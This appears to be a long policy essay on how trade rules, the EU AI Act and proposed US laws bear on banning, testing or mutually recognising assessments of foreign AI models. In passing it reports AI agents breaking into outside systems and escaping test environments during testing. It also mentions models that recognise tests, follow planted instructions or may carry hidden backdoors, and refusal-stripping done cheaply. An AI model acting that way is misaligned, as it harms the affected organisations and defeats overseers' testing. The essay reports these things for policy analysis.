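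A phone with a model inside it is plainly a good. Hosted access looks like a service, since the customer pays for answers and never receives the model. Downloaded weights are harder to classify because they resemble software on a disc, but no disc crosses the border. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that treating all generative AI as a good is untenable and that the services rules fit better.

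If model weights are goods, a WTO member may not ban imports of them from another member unless an exception applies, and it must treat like products equally well wherever they come from. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade then also applies, so technical requirements may not restrict trade more than their purpose requires.

If model weights count as services, a WTO member must still treat suppliers from all other members alike. But it has to give them market access and equal treatment with domestic suppliers only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments.

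If model weights are neither goods nor services, a government could restrict them as it liked until WTO members agreed on new rules. Chander, in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, rejects this idea because the GATS covers any measure affecting trade in services, whatever technology the supplier uses. China once argued that its commitment on distributing sound recordings did not cover electronic distribution. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that it did, regardless of whether electronic distribution had been feasible when China joined.

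A case can still depend on which sector a model falls under. Chander counts at least 77 countries with commitments on data processing, a sector that probably covers general-purpose models like Kimi. A model that diagnoses skin cancer is more likely to count as a health service. A country with commitments on data processing but not on health services could therefore ban foreign diagnostic models without breaking a market-access commitment.

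### Customs duties on downloads

From 1998, WTO members repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise expired in March 2026, at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. The United States had wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, and the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension that 164 members supported. Jose's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) explains that Brazil and Turkey preferred the usual two-year extension, and that Turkey said in May it would no longer block a temporary one. The WTO's General Council met on 5 and 6 October without reaching a decision, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026).

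Smaller groups have partly filled the gap. Since 8 May, 23 members have promised not to charge one another such duties. A group of 67 plans to apply an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that would permanently ban them among its parties. But at the October meeting, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and the European Union defended her right to do so (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026)).

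The expiry changes little for AI models. Free model weights have no price to tax, and customs officers would struggle to determine when a hosted model had entered the country or what it was worth. The promise never prevented bans, and, as Jose explains, it was a political commitment that members could not enforce through WTO disputes.

### Taking a ban through the rules

Suppose a country forbids its companies to use any model developed in China. Suppose also that the models count as services and that the country has opened its data processing sector to foreign suppliers. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot could not bring a WTO case, because only governments can, so China would have to bring it.

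China would first have to show that its models are "like" the ones the country still admits. Chander explains that for services, this depends mainly on whether the suppliers compete. Chinese and American suppliers clearly do, and the Appellate Body has accepted that panels may presume likeness when a rule distinguishes only by origin. The ban would then be discriminatory, because it would treat Chinese suppliers worse than British or domestic ones.

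The importing country might argue that a dangerous model is not "like" a safe one. In a 2001 case on trade in goods, the WTO's Appellate Body considered the risk of cancer when it compared asbestos, which France had banned, with safer fibres. But this argument requires evidence about the models, and a developer's nationality isn't enough because developers from the same country differ too much.

China would also claim that the ban broke the importing country's market-access commitment. In the leading case, US-Gambling, Antigua and Barbuda challenged three US federal laws that prohibited its companies from taking bets from Americans over the internet. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had opened its gambling sector, apparently without meaning to, and that a ban on remote supply limited the number of suppliers because it was in effect a quota of zero.

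The treaty refers to limits in the form of numerical quotas. The American Society of International Law's analysis argues that the Appellate Body stretched those words to cover any rule with the same effect as a quota. The legal scholar Regan (2007) stresses that the ruling seems to condemn even a ban that applies equally to domestic and foreign companies. A government that banned all foreign hosting of AI models to keep users' prompts at home could therefore break its commitments even if the ban named no country.

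A government that breaks a GATS commitment can still defend its measure under the agreement's exceptions. These cover measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health, or to enforce laws on matters such as privacy and safety. The public-order exception requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious" threat to a fundamental interest of society. To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel considers how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. The panel then asks whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available to the government.

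The United States passed this test in US-Gambling. The Appellate Body agreed that US laws were necessary to protect public morals and order, given concerns about money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The panel had faulted the United States for not consulting Antigua first, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding because talks with an uncertain outcome did not count as an alternative to the laws.

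The United States lost because a government that relies on an exception may not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a restriction on trade. Another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its prohibitions applied to those companies as well as to foreign ones.

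A ban on Chinese models would probably be harder to justify as necessary than the gambling laws were, at least if the government defended it as data protection. Requiring companies to run the models on local servers would keep prompts out of China and restrict much less trade. A ban would be easier to defend as protection against hidden backdoors, because no available test could rule them out. A ban on domestic use would do almost nothing to stop attacks by foreign criminals.

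The requirement to be even-handed could be just as hard to meet. If a government excluded Kimi K3.1 Pro because it obeys planted instructions, it would have to explain why companies could still use Nvidia's Nemotron, which did worse in Gray Swan's tests. The United States had a similar problem with betting on horse races when it defended its ban on online gambling.

### Shrimp, turtles and foreign laboratories

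Trade lawyers have long argued over whether a country may refuse a product because of how foreigners make it. This matters for AI because the most serious harms from foreign models may start in the developer's laboratory. The best-known case is US-Shrimp. American law required shrimp boats to use a device that lets sea turtles escape from the nets, and barred shrimp from countries without a similar requirement. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

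In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the principle behind the law. A government may make access to its market depend on how exporters produce something, it held, and conserving turtles was a legitimate reason. But it objected to how the United States had applied the law:

- It insisted on essentially the same programme everywhere, without asking whether another method would protect turtles as well.
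- It turned away shrimp from boats that used the device if their country had no certificate.
- It negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained.
- It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants four months.
- It gave countries no proper hearing and no reasons when it refused to certify them.

The United States kept the law but began to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and made a real effort to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the law again and lost in 2001.

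A ban on every Chinese model would repeat the second mistake on the list, because it would shut out careful developers along with careless ones. A process standard would be more likely to be allowed if developers could meet it in more than one way and could answer objections before the government excluded their models. Such a standard might fit the rules on services particularly well. Chander points out that governments often regulate services through the provider's methods and qualifications, as they do with accountants and engineers, because customers can't easily judge the result.

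The analogy is weak on one point because the United States relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, which only requires a measure to relate to its aim. The GATS has no such exception, so a government that feared an escaped model would have to show that its rule was necessary to protect life or public order. The United States had a stake in how Asian boats caught shrimp because the turtles swam through American waters. An escaped agent or stolen weights can reach any country, so an importing government could probably claim a similar stake in how a laboratory in Beijing operates.

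### The security exception

A government that expected to lose these arguments would probably turn to national security. Both the GATT and the GATS let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances. The most relevant to AI are when the action relates to supplying the armed forces, or is taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations".

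For decades it was unclear whether a panel could review a national security claim. A panel first ruled on the question in 2019, in Russia-Traffic in Transit. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia, and it argued that the panel had no power to question its reasons. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether an emergency existed, which it took to mean armed conflict, latent conflict, or heightened tension or crisis. It let Russia define its own security interests in good faith, and asked only whether the restrictions were a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly met the panel's definition of an emergency.

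Later panels used much the same test with different results. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but found no plausible connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company pirating Qatari sports broadcasts. In December 2022 panels rejected the United States' argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. That month another panel reviewed an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China", and found that relations had deteriorated, but not enough to amount to an emergency.

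The Hong Kong ruling would be a problem for a general ban on Chinese AI. The United States and China have serious disputes, but they have been setting up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, which makes it hard to argue that there is an emergency. A narrower rule for defence contractors, like the one Senator Cotton proposed, could rely on the exception for military supplies, which does not require an emergency.

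The United States rejects this line of cases. It maintains that each member is the sole judge of its own security, so once a member invokes the exception, a panel can only record that it did so. The exception's wording partly supports this view, since it refers to what the member itself "considers necessary". But under this reading, any government could escape any WTO rule by mentioning security. France, for example, could cite the June 2026 shutdown to exclude American models, and Washington would have no legal ground to object.

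### Who would enforce a ruling?

In practice the United States can usually prevent a final ruling against it by appealing. The Appellate Body has not been able to hear appeals since 2019, because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges, which it has now done 100 times (Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). A defendant can also delay a case by blocking a request for a panel, but only once. The United States did this to Brazil on 24 November 2026 in a dispute over tariffs, and Brazil can force the panel through by asking again in December (Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026)).

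Appealing a WTO panel's ruling to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, leaves the ruling without legal force. In September 2026, the WTO's head of legal affairs counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings this way.

The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitration instead. China could therefore get a binding ruling on a European ban, but not on an American one.

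Even a final ruling may change little. After US-Gambling, the United States kept its ban and moved to withdraw its commitment on gambling. Antigua obtained permission to suspend its obligations on American intellectual property, up to $21 million a year, which is too little to put much pressure on the United States. The case also took about two years to reach the Appellate Body's ruling, and at Moonshot's recent pace, a model would be several versions out of date by then.

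The rules still matter, because smaller countries depend on them more than the United States does and because a government that ignores them gives others an excuse to treat its developers the same way. But China's most effective response to an American ban would be to retaliate directly, with or without a ruling.

### Clauses on source code

Some trade agreements limit what a regulator may ask a foreign developer to reveal. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, has a typical clause that bars a government from demanding access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. Negotiators wrote these clauses mainly to stop governments from extracting trade secrets.

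The same agreement lets a regulator or court require source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, provided it protects the code from disclosure. An inquiry into a particular model after an accident would clearly qualify. A standing rule requiring every developer to hand over its training code before release might not qualify, because it looks like the condition of entry that the agreement forbids. A regulator could reduce the risk of breaching the agreement by examining models one at a time and on the developer's premises.

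It is also uncertain whether the clauses cover weights. Programmers write source code but not weights, so a government could argue that the clauses don't stop it from demanding weights. A developer could reply that weights contain the secrets the clauses protect.

Clauses of this kind don't bind the United States and China towards each other, so they would not stop the US government from asking Moonshot for its training code. They matter more between allies, for example if Japan wanted to inspect an American developer. They may also spread more slowly now. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such rules in the WTO's e-commerce talks, to leave more room for regulation. The WTO notes that the text negotiators settled on in July 2024 leaves out source code.

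### AI nationalism and the demand for proof

The trade scholar Susan Aaronson (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that the United States, China and the European Union are favouring their own AI developers at other countries' expense. She argues that this could violate the norm of non-discrimination, the principle behind all these rules. Her examples include a European programme that offers supercomputers only to European organisations, rules that keep data inside a country, and American controls on chip exports. She expects such policies to entrench a few giant companies, slow innovation and reduce trust between governments.

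Aaronson is rightly cautious in her legal claim, because WTO rules leave governments considerable freedom to subsidise domestic companies and, as she acknowledges, trade agreements contain exceptions for health, privacy and security. She also finds the evidence on innovation mixed, since competition from Chinese imports seems to have encouraged it in Europe and reduced it in the United States. Her argument applies more directly to an import ban than to most of her examples, because a ban excludes foreign suppliers outright.

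People who fear hidden backdoors would reply that security can't wait for proof, because the first good evidence of a backdoor may be an attack. Trade law partly accommodates this view. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body held that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government may even restrict imports provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, as long as it keeps looking for better evidence and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time.

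That agreement doesn't cover AI, but its conditions would be appropriate for a ban on models whose training nobody can inspect. Without those conditions, a government could cite a lack of evidence indefinitely without looking for any. A government that used this argument only against Chinese models would also have to explain why it treats unexamined American models differently. The most plausible reason is the Chinese government's power over Chinese developers.

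### A ban and an equal test compared

The table compares a ban on all Chinese models with a rule that every model, domestic or foreign, must pass the same safety test.

| Legal question | Ban by country of origin | Same test for all models |
|---|---|---|
| Does it discriminate? | Yes, openly | Not openly, though it could in effect |
| Does it break a market-access commitment? | Yes, if the country has opened the sector | Probably not, unless a whole category of supply can't pass |
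| Is it necessary? | Hard to show where local hosting or testing would work | Easier to show if the test measures the danger |
| Is it even-handed? | Not if similar domestic models stay on sale | Yes, if the government also enforces it at home |
| Can a foreign developer qualify? | No | Yes |
| Does it need the security exception? | Almost certainly | Probably not |

Applying the same test to foreign and domestic models is clearly safer in law than restricting only foreign ones. The WTO confirms that the GATS lets members set qualification requirements for suppliers as long as the requirements don't discriminate. But a badly designed test could still fail a legal challenge. Chander warns about rules that apply only above a certain size, because a government can set the threshold just above the size of its own companies. A country with no frontier developers could set a threshold that covers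 every American and Chinese model but none of its own.

A test could also exclude an entire way of supplying AI. For instance, a rule that developers must keep control of a model after release would exclude all open-weight models, and China could compare it to the American ban on remote gambling. The government would have to show that no milder rule would control the danger. It could argue this reasonably well about models that help people build biological weapons, but much less convincingly about a small model that summarises customer complaints.

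## Could testing at entry or mutual recognition replace a ban?

The EU's AI Act already applies the same conditions to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, whether it is based in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou. These conditions require much more than a product test.

### What the EU asks of foreign developers

The Act puts most duties on a model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider can be based anywhere. A model enters the EU market when it first becomes available there, whether through an API, downloadable weights, a cloud service or a product built on it. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, a threshold the best-known chatbots passed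 years ago.

Every provider must document how it trained and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has complied, keeps the documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. Regulators therefore have somebody in Europe to question. Italy had nobody when the companies behind DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to them. But the representative depends on the provider for its information.

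Stricter duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, though that threshold is under review. It can designate other models too. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. They must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect both the weights and the computers that hold them. Several of these duties are process standards, and an importing government could not check compliance with them from a downloaded copy of the model.

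Open-weight models get only a limited exemption. If the licence is free and the weights, architecture and usage information are public, the provider can skip the documentation and the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. By ChinaTalk's count in October, the largest Chinese model had used about 2 × 10^25 operations in training, twice the EU threshold for systemic risk, so its developer could not rely on the exemption. Kimi K3's licence might not qualify as free anyway, because large cloud sellers have to pay. A small Qwen model that runs on a laptop would probably be exempt.

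These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that a recent amendment postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

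The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A €15 million fine would be about 15 per cent of DeepSeek's annual revenue at its recent rate, though the Commission might struggle to collect it. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. Before that, the AI Office may negotiate with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. Withdrawal would work for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for published weights.

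### The first European investigations

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring, and others training data and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions. She confirmed that requests had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

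The American cases will test how far the Act applies to models still in the laboratory. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office judged the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient, and is asking, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover tests before release. If they are right, the most demanding process standards now in force would not cover accidents like OpenAI's in July 2026. The duty to notify the Commission during development suggests that at least some obligations begin before release, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this.

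It is also unclear whether the European conditions will make models safer elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views. On one, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full paperwork. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, apply to the model itself and so benefit every customer. Both could be right, because better server security protects people in Brazil even though a summary of training data does not.

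### A safety test for the American market

Under Just Security's simpler proposal for the United States, any model could enter the market if it passed tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and the government could withdraw it if later testing revealed a flaw. The proposal leaves open who would do the testing. It could be an industry body under government supervision, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested, or a network of private auditors supervised by CAISI. To enforce a testing requirement, MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, would require cloud companies, Hugging Face and the software-sharing site GitHub to make sure that a foreign open-weight model had its safety certificate before they hosted it.

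Congress has not come close to passing such a rule. The main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verifiers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This is more like an audit than a test that models must pass before entry. Representative Gottheimer's bill, which would have the NSA examine models before release, is closer to the Just Security proposal.

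As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would probably cover no Chinese model. Its official summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The words "foreign commerce" could cover Moonshot, but no Chinese model had come near that threshold by October. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which according to PolicyRisk are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The next generation of Chinese models may pass 10^26. Until then, the bill, though it looks neutral, would burden American companies and probably leave out the Chinese models that some people consider more dangerous.

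In November Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Like Gottheimer's bill, it will lapse in January unless it passes first.

### Developers who refuse

A developer's refusal to cooperate matters less for open-weight models, because testers can download the weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also tests Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not negotiated special access with their developers, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Politico. An American cloud company that wanted to host Kimi could apply for a certificate itself, much as an importer can pay to have a foreign machine tested.

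Entry conditions are harder to apply when they require information about the laboratory that developed the model. Under American law, if a foreign factory refuses inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its drugs are treated as adulterated and cannot enter the country. A similar rule for AI would set standards for how models are developed and exclude those from developers that refuse inspection. A developer that let inspectors in could qualify on its own merits. But a Chinese developer might need an export licence to show inspectors its training code, and the Chinese government could refuse to grant one. The rule would then in effect ban that developer's models.

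Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the provider's duties. Those duties include documenting how the model was trained, which the company could hardly do without having been involved, so the rule probably discourages it from using the model at all.

### Weights that arrive before the test

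A thorough test can take longer than a developer waits before publishing weights. Moonshot waited eleven days with Kimi K3, while CAISI needed a month to assess GLM-5.2.

An American rule requiring tests at entry can't delay a release in Beijing, so attackers could download the model while law-abiding hosts waited for the test results. Testing would still protect the customers of American cloud companies from a model that writes insecure code or follows planted instructions, and a failed test would warn defenders.

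Waiting for the test would also reduce the time a developer has to sell each model as its newest. If the test took a month and the developer released a major model every six months, it would lose about a sixth of that time, so it would have a reason to submit the model early. Moonshot wanted the big American cloud companies to sell K3 services, and it might well have handed over the weights a month in advance if those companies could not sell them until the model had passed. A developer with no commercial ties to the United States would not have this reason to submit early.

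### Models that change after the test

A certificate can cover only the exact files that the tester examined, and a model that is later retrained may behave quite differently. The EU guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than one-third of the computing power of the original training. Anysphere used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the Kimi base, so it would count as a provider in Europe, although its duties would cover only its own changes. Computing power is a fair measure of how much work went into a change, but it is a poor measure of the danger. The researchers who stripped a model's refusals for less than 20 cents would never come near the threshold.

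Testers could deal with part of this by trying to remove an open-weight model's safeguards before measuring what it can do, since a criminal would use it without them. A sufficiently capable open-weight model would then fail however carefully its developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests. A developer could still pass by leaving out dangerous abilities, as Tencent reportedly did when it cut hacking functions from Hy4.

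Such a test would burden American open-weight developers just as much, and Congress might not accept that. No one has set a pass mark for loss of control, either. If escaping from a test environment counts as failure, both Kimi K3 and OpenAI's models fail. According to Just Security, passing would reduce the risk to "a manageable level", which seems optimistic given how often models recognise a test. A more modest case for the proposal is that it would catch some dangerous products without excluding careful developers, provided the government was willing to fail an American company.

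### Accepting results and accepting standards

If every importing country ran its own tests, developers would repeat much the same procedure dozens of times, and small countries could not afford to test models well. Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's assessments as sufficient for its own market, or makes the much larger concession of accepting the other's standards.

If Japan wanted to rely on British assessments of AI models, it would first write its own standard, for example that an agent must resist 95 per cent of a set of hijacking attacks. British officials would propose a laboratory, and Japanese officials would visit it, repeat some of its work and decide whether it was competent. The laboratory would then test models against the Japanese standard, and Japan would admit those that passed. Japan would keep control over how safe a model must be, as well as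 the right to run spot checks and to stop accepting the laboratory's certificates.

If Japan instead accepted the British standard, any model legal in Britain would be legal in Japan, even if Britain required agents to resist only 80 per cent of the attacks. Australia and New Zealand have an arrangement like this for most goods. The EU has applied a similar principle among its members since 1979, when its court ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol.

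| What the importing government accepts | Whose standard applies | Who checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tests | The importer's | A laboratory in the exporting country | Telecommunications equipment, US and EU |
| Factory inspections | Each side's own, once both judge them equivalent | The exporting country's inspectors | Medicines, US and EU |
| Standards | The exporter's | The exporting country's authorities | Most goods, Australia and New Zealand |

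An importing government usually can't inspect a foreign AI laboratory, but the laboratory's own government can. Recognizing those inspections could therefore give the importing government information about how a model was developed, which tests of the model itself leave out.

### Drug factories and electrical equipment

In 1998 the United States and the European Union signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six kinds of products. The parts on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic interference worked fairly soon. The part on drug factories worked only later, and the part on electrical safety never has.

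A drug can pass a laboratory test and still come from a dirty factory that will contaminate the next batch, so regulators inspect how manufacturers work. The 1998 agreement gave the FDA and its European counterparts three years to decide whether their inspections were equivalent. The FDA did not finish in time, and that part of the agreement went unused for more than a decade. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectors. From 2014 American officials watched European inspectorates audit one another and assessed each member state separately. The FDA also agreed to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. Recognition began with eight European countries in November 2017 and did not reach all 28 EU members until July 2019.

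Each side kept the right to inspect any factory itself, and the agreement at first left out some sensitive products, such as vaccines. A main benefit was that the FDA could spend less time in Germany and France and more in countries such as China and India, whose inspections it did not recognise. An AI agreement among allies could likewise let a small institute like CAISI spend less time on allies' models and more on those from other countries.

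The agreement was supposed to let European laboratories certify electrical equipment for American workplaces, but this part never came into operation. Electrical safety had looked easier, because a laboratory can test a kettle or a drill without visiting the factory. Europe let manufacturers of most electrical goods declare for themselves that they met the rules, while the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required independent laboratories to test much of the equipment used in workplaces, and approved those laboratories itself. The Europeans expected OSHA to trust the laboratories their governments had chosen, but OSHA insisted on examining each one as thoroughly as an American applicant. The United States had little reason to compromise, since its manufacturers could already sell in Europe on their own declaration.

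Neither government thought the other was hostile, and nobody suspected that an electrical appliance could recognise when it was being tested. Even so, OSHA would not give up its own judgement. The drug regulators gave up theirs only after watching each other work for years, and the industry they inspected changes slowly. If two AI institutes took even a tenth as long, Moonshot would release about four major models before they finished.

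### When recognition beats national rules

Arnaud Costinot's *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (2008) compares two ways of handling product standards. Under national treatment, each country sets its own standard and applies it equally to domestic and foreign goods. Under mutual recognition, each country admits any good that meets the exporting country's standard. Costinot finds that national treatment tends to make standards too strict, because a government ignores part of the cost to foreign producers, while mutual recognition tends to make them too lax, because the exporting government ignores harm to foreign consumers. Mutual recognition does better when the harm from using the product is small, and national treatment when it is large.

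Suppose, for example, that a safeguard would cost a foreign developer $100 million and prevent $30 million of harm, $20 million of it in the developer's own country and $10 million in the importing country. The safeguard isn't worth having, but the importing government demands it because the foreign developer pays, and the world loses $70 million. Under mutual recognition, the developer's government compares the $100 million cost with the $20 million benefit at home and rightly doesn't require the safeguard.

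If the safeguard would instead prevent $1 billion of harm in the importing country, that country's government again demands it, and the world gains $920 million. Under mutual recognition, nobody gets the safeguard, because the developer's government still counts only its own $20 million. The loss from an overly strict rule can't exceed the cost of complying with it, but the loss from a lax rule grows with the harm it allows.

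Recognition of standards would therefore be sensible for a model that sometimes gives rude answers, but Costinot's result favours keeping national standards for one that could help a terrorist or spread insecure code through hospitals. The result doesn't count against accepting foreign test results, since the importing government still decides what counts as a pass. It also concerns only harm from using a product. If an agent escaped from a laboratory, the harm would fall on many countries at once, and no single importing government would count more than its own share.

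*The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) reaches a related result. In its model, companies adapt their products to each country's tastes, and their fixed costs rise with the difference between versions. If products can harm only their buyers, companies choose the right designs without regulation. But governments are tempted to write rules that suit domestic firms, so that foreign firms face higher costs and production moves home. National treatment doesn't prevent this, because a rule can apply to everyone and still fit local products best. Mutual recognition does prevent it, because a foreign firm need only satisfy its own government.

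When using a product harms other people in the same country, companies need regulation, and mutual recognition alone no longer gives an efficient result. Governments then have to negotiate the details of the rules, but the rules need not be identical, because tastes still differ between countries.

Almost every country wants AI models to resist planted instructions, and a hijacked agent can hurt people who never chose to use it. A common standard for resistance to planted instructions would therefore sacrifice little variety and would save developers from making several versions. No common standard is possible for political content, because China wants models to avoid subjects that Americans expect them to discuss. Governments could still agree on a standard for planted instructions without discussing political content.

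### Which governments could do the testing?

The United States and Britain have the strongest institutes. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release in 2024, and then one from OpenAI. They worked together again on Kimi K3 in 2026. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France also have institutes or similar bodies. In the EU, the Joint Research Centre and the cybersecurity agency ENISA are to build a common testing platform. LB.ua reports that ENISA has access to leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and is also testing several Chinese open-weight models.

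In November 2024, ten members, including all of these governments and Kenya, set up what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run several joint testing exercises, including one in 2025 on agents that might leak data or help with fraud and cyberattacks. The exercises focused mainly on testing methods. Small choices, such as how many attempts a model gets or how a tester words the task, can change the model's score. Two governments need to know that they are measuring the same thing before they can accept each other's certificates.

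None of this is mutual recognition. The institutes share methods and sometimes results, but they don't issue certificates that another government has to accept. The United States and Singapore have published a comparison of their voluntary AI frameworks, which helps companies follow both but doesn't give them access to a market. The AI Act allows the EU to make agreements under which foreign bodies certify products for Europe. That provision covers high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, but not general-purpose models. The rules on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

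Most governments also have no requirement that a foreign certificate could satisfy. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies can act on what they find. A government in that position could still use a British or American test, without a treaty, when deciding what to buy for its own offices.

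Confidentiality is a practical obstacle to mutual recognition. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets in the documents it receives from developers, so it could not simply forward Anthropic's security plans to regulators in Tokyo. The drug regulators needed a special commitment to exchange full reports, and AI institutes would probably need one too.

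Recognition also reduces safety, because it removes a second check. If two institutes each have a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, and their methods are independent, at least one of them will find it 84 per cent of the time. If one government accepts the other's result without testing the model itself, the chance falls to 60 per cent. Much of the benefit of a second check disappears if both institutes run the same tests, so they would do better to divide the work. Britain could concentrate on hacking, for example, while Japan looked at planted instructions in Japanese.

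The Atlantic Council favours shared standards for evaluation and security with European and other democratic allies. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would also have had federal agencies form coalitions on standards with "like-minded governments", expressly excluding China. Allies are the easiest partners, but an agreement among them would leave out China, whose models Washington is thinking of banning.

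### Recognition between rivals

Mutual recognition depends on trusting the government that does the assessing. The United States and China each have reasons to doubt the other, so neither is likely to accept the other's certificates. A Chinese regulator would be judging companies that Beijing wants to succeed, and some Chinese officials may see hacking ability as an asset. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls and whose secretary has called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities told users this year to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that flaws in them allowed American surveillance.

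A certificate quickly becomes less useful as trust in the assessor falls. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious flaw, and an honest assessor catches 16 of them and passes all the sound models. A model that passes then has about a 5 per cent chance of being flawed. If there is an even chance that the assessor passes everything made by its own country's companies, the risk for a model from one of those companies rises to 13 per cent. If the assessor certainly does so, the risk is 20 per cent, the same as with no test. A government's certificate would give no assurance against a backdoor that the government itself had ordered.

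A distrusted assessor is more believable when it reports that a model is dangerous than when it reports that the model is safe. If the Chinese government warned that a Chinese model could attack power grids, other governments would have little reason to suspect it of exaggerating. They could therefore act on such warnings even if they didn't accept China's approvals.

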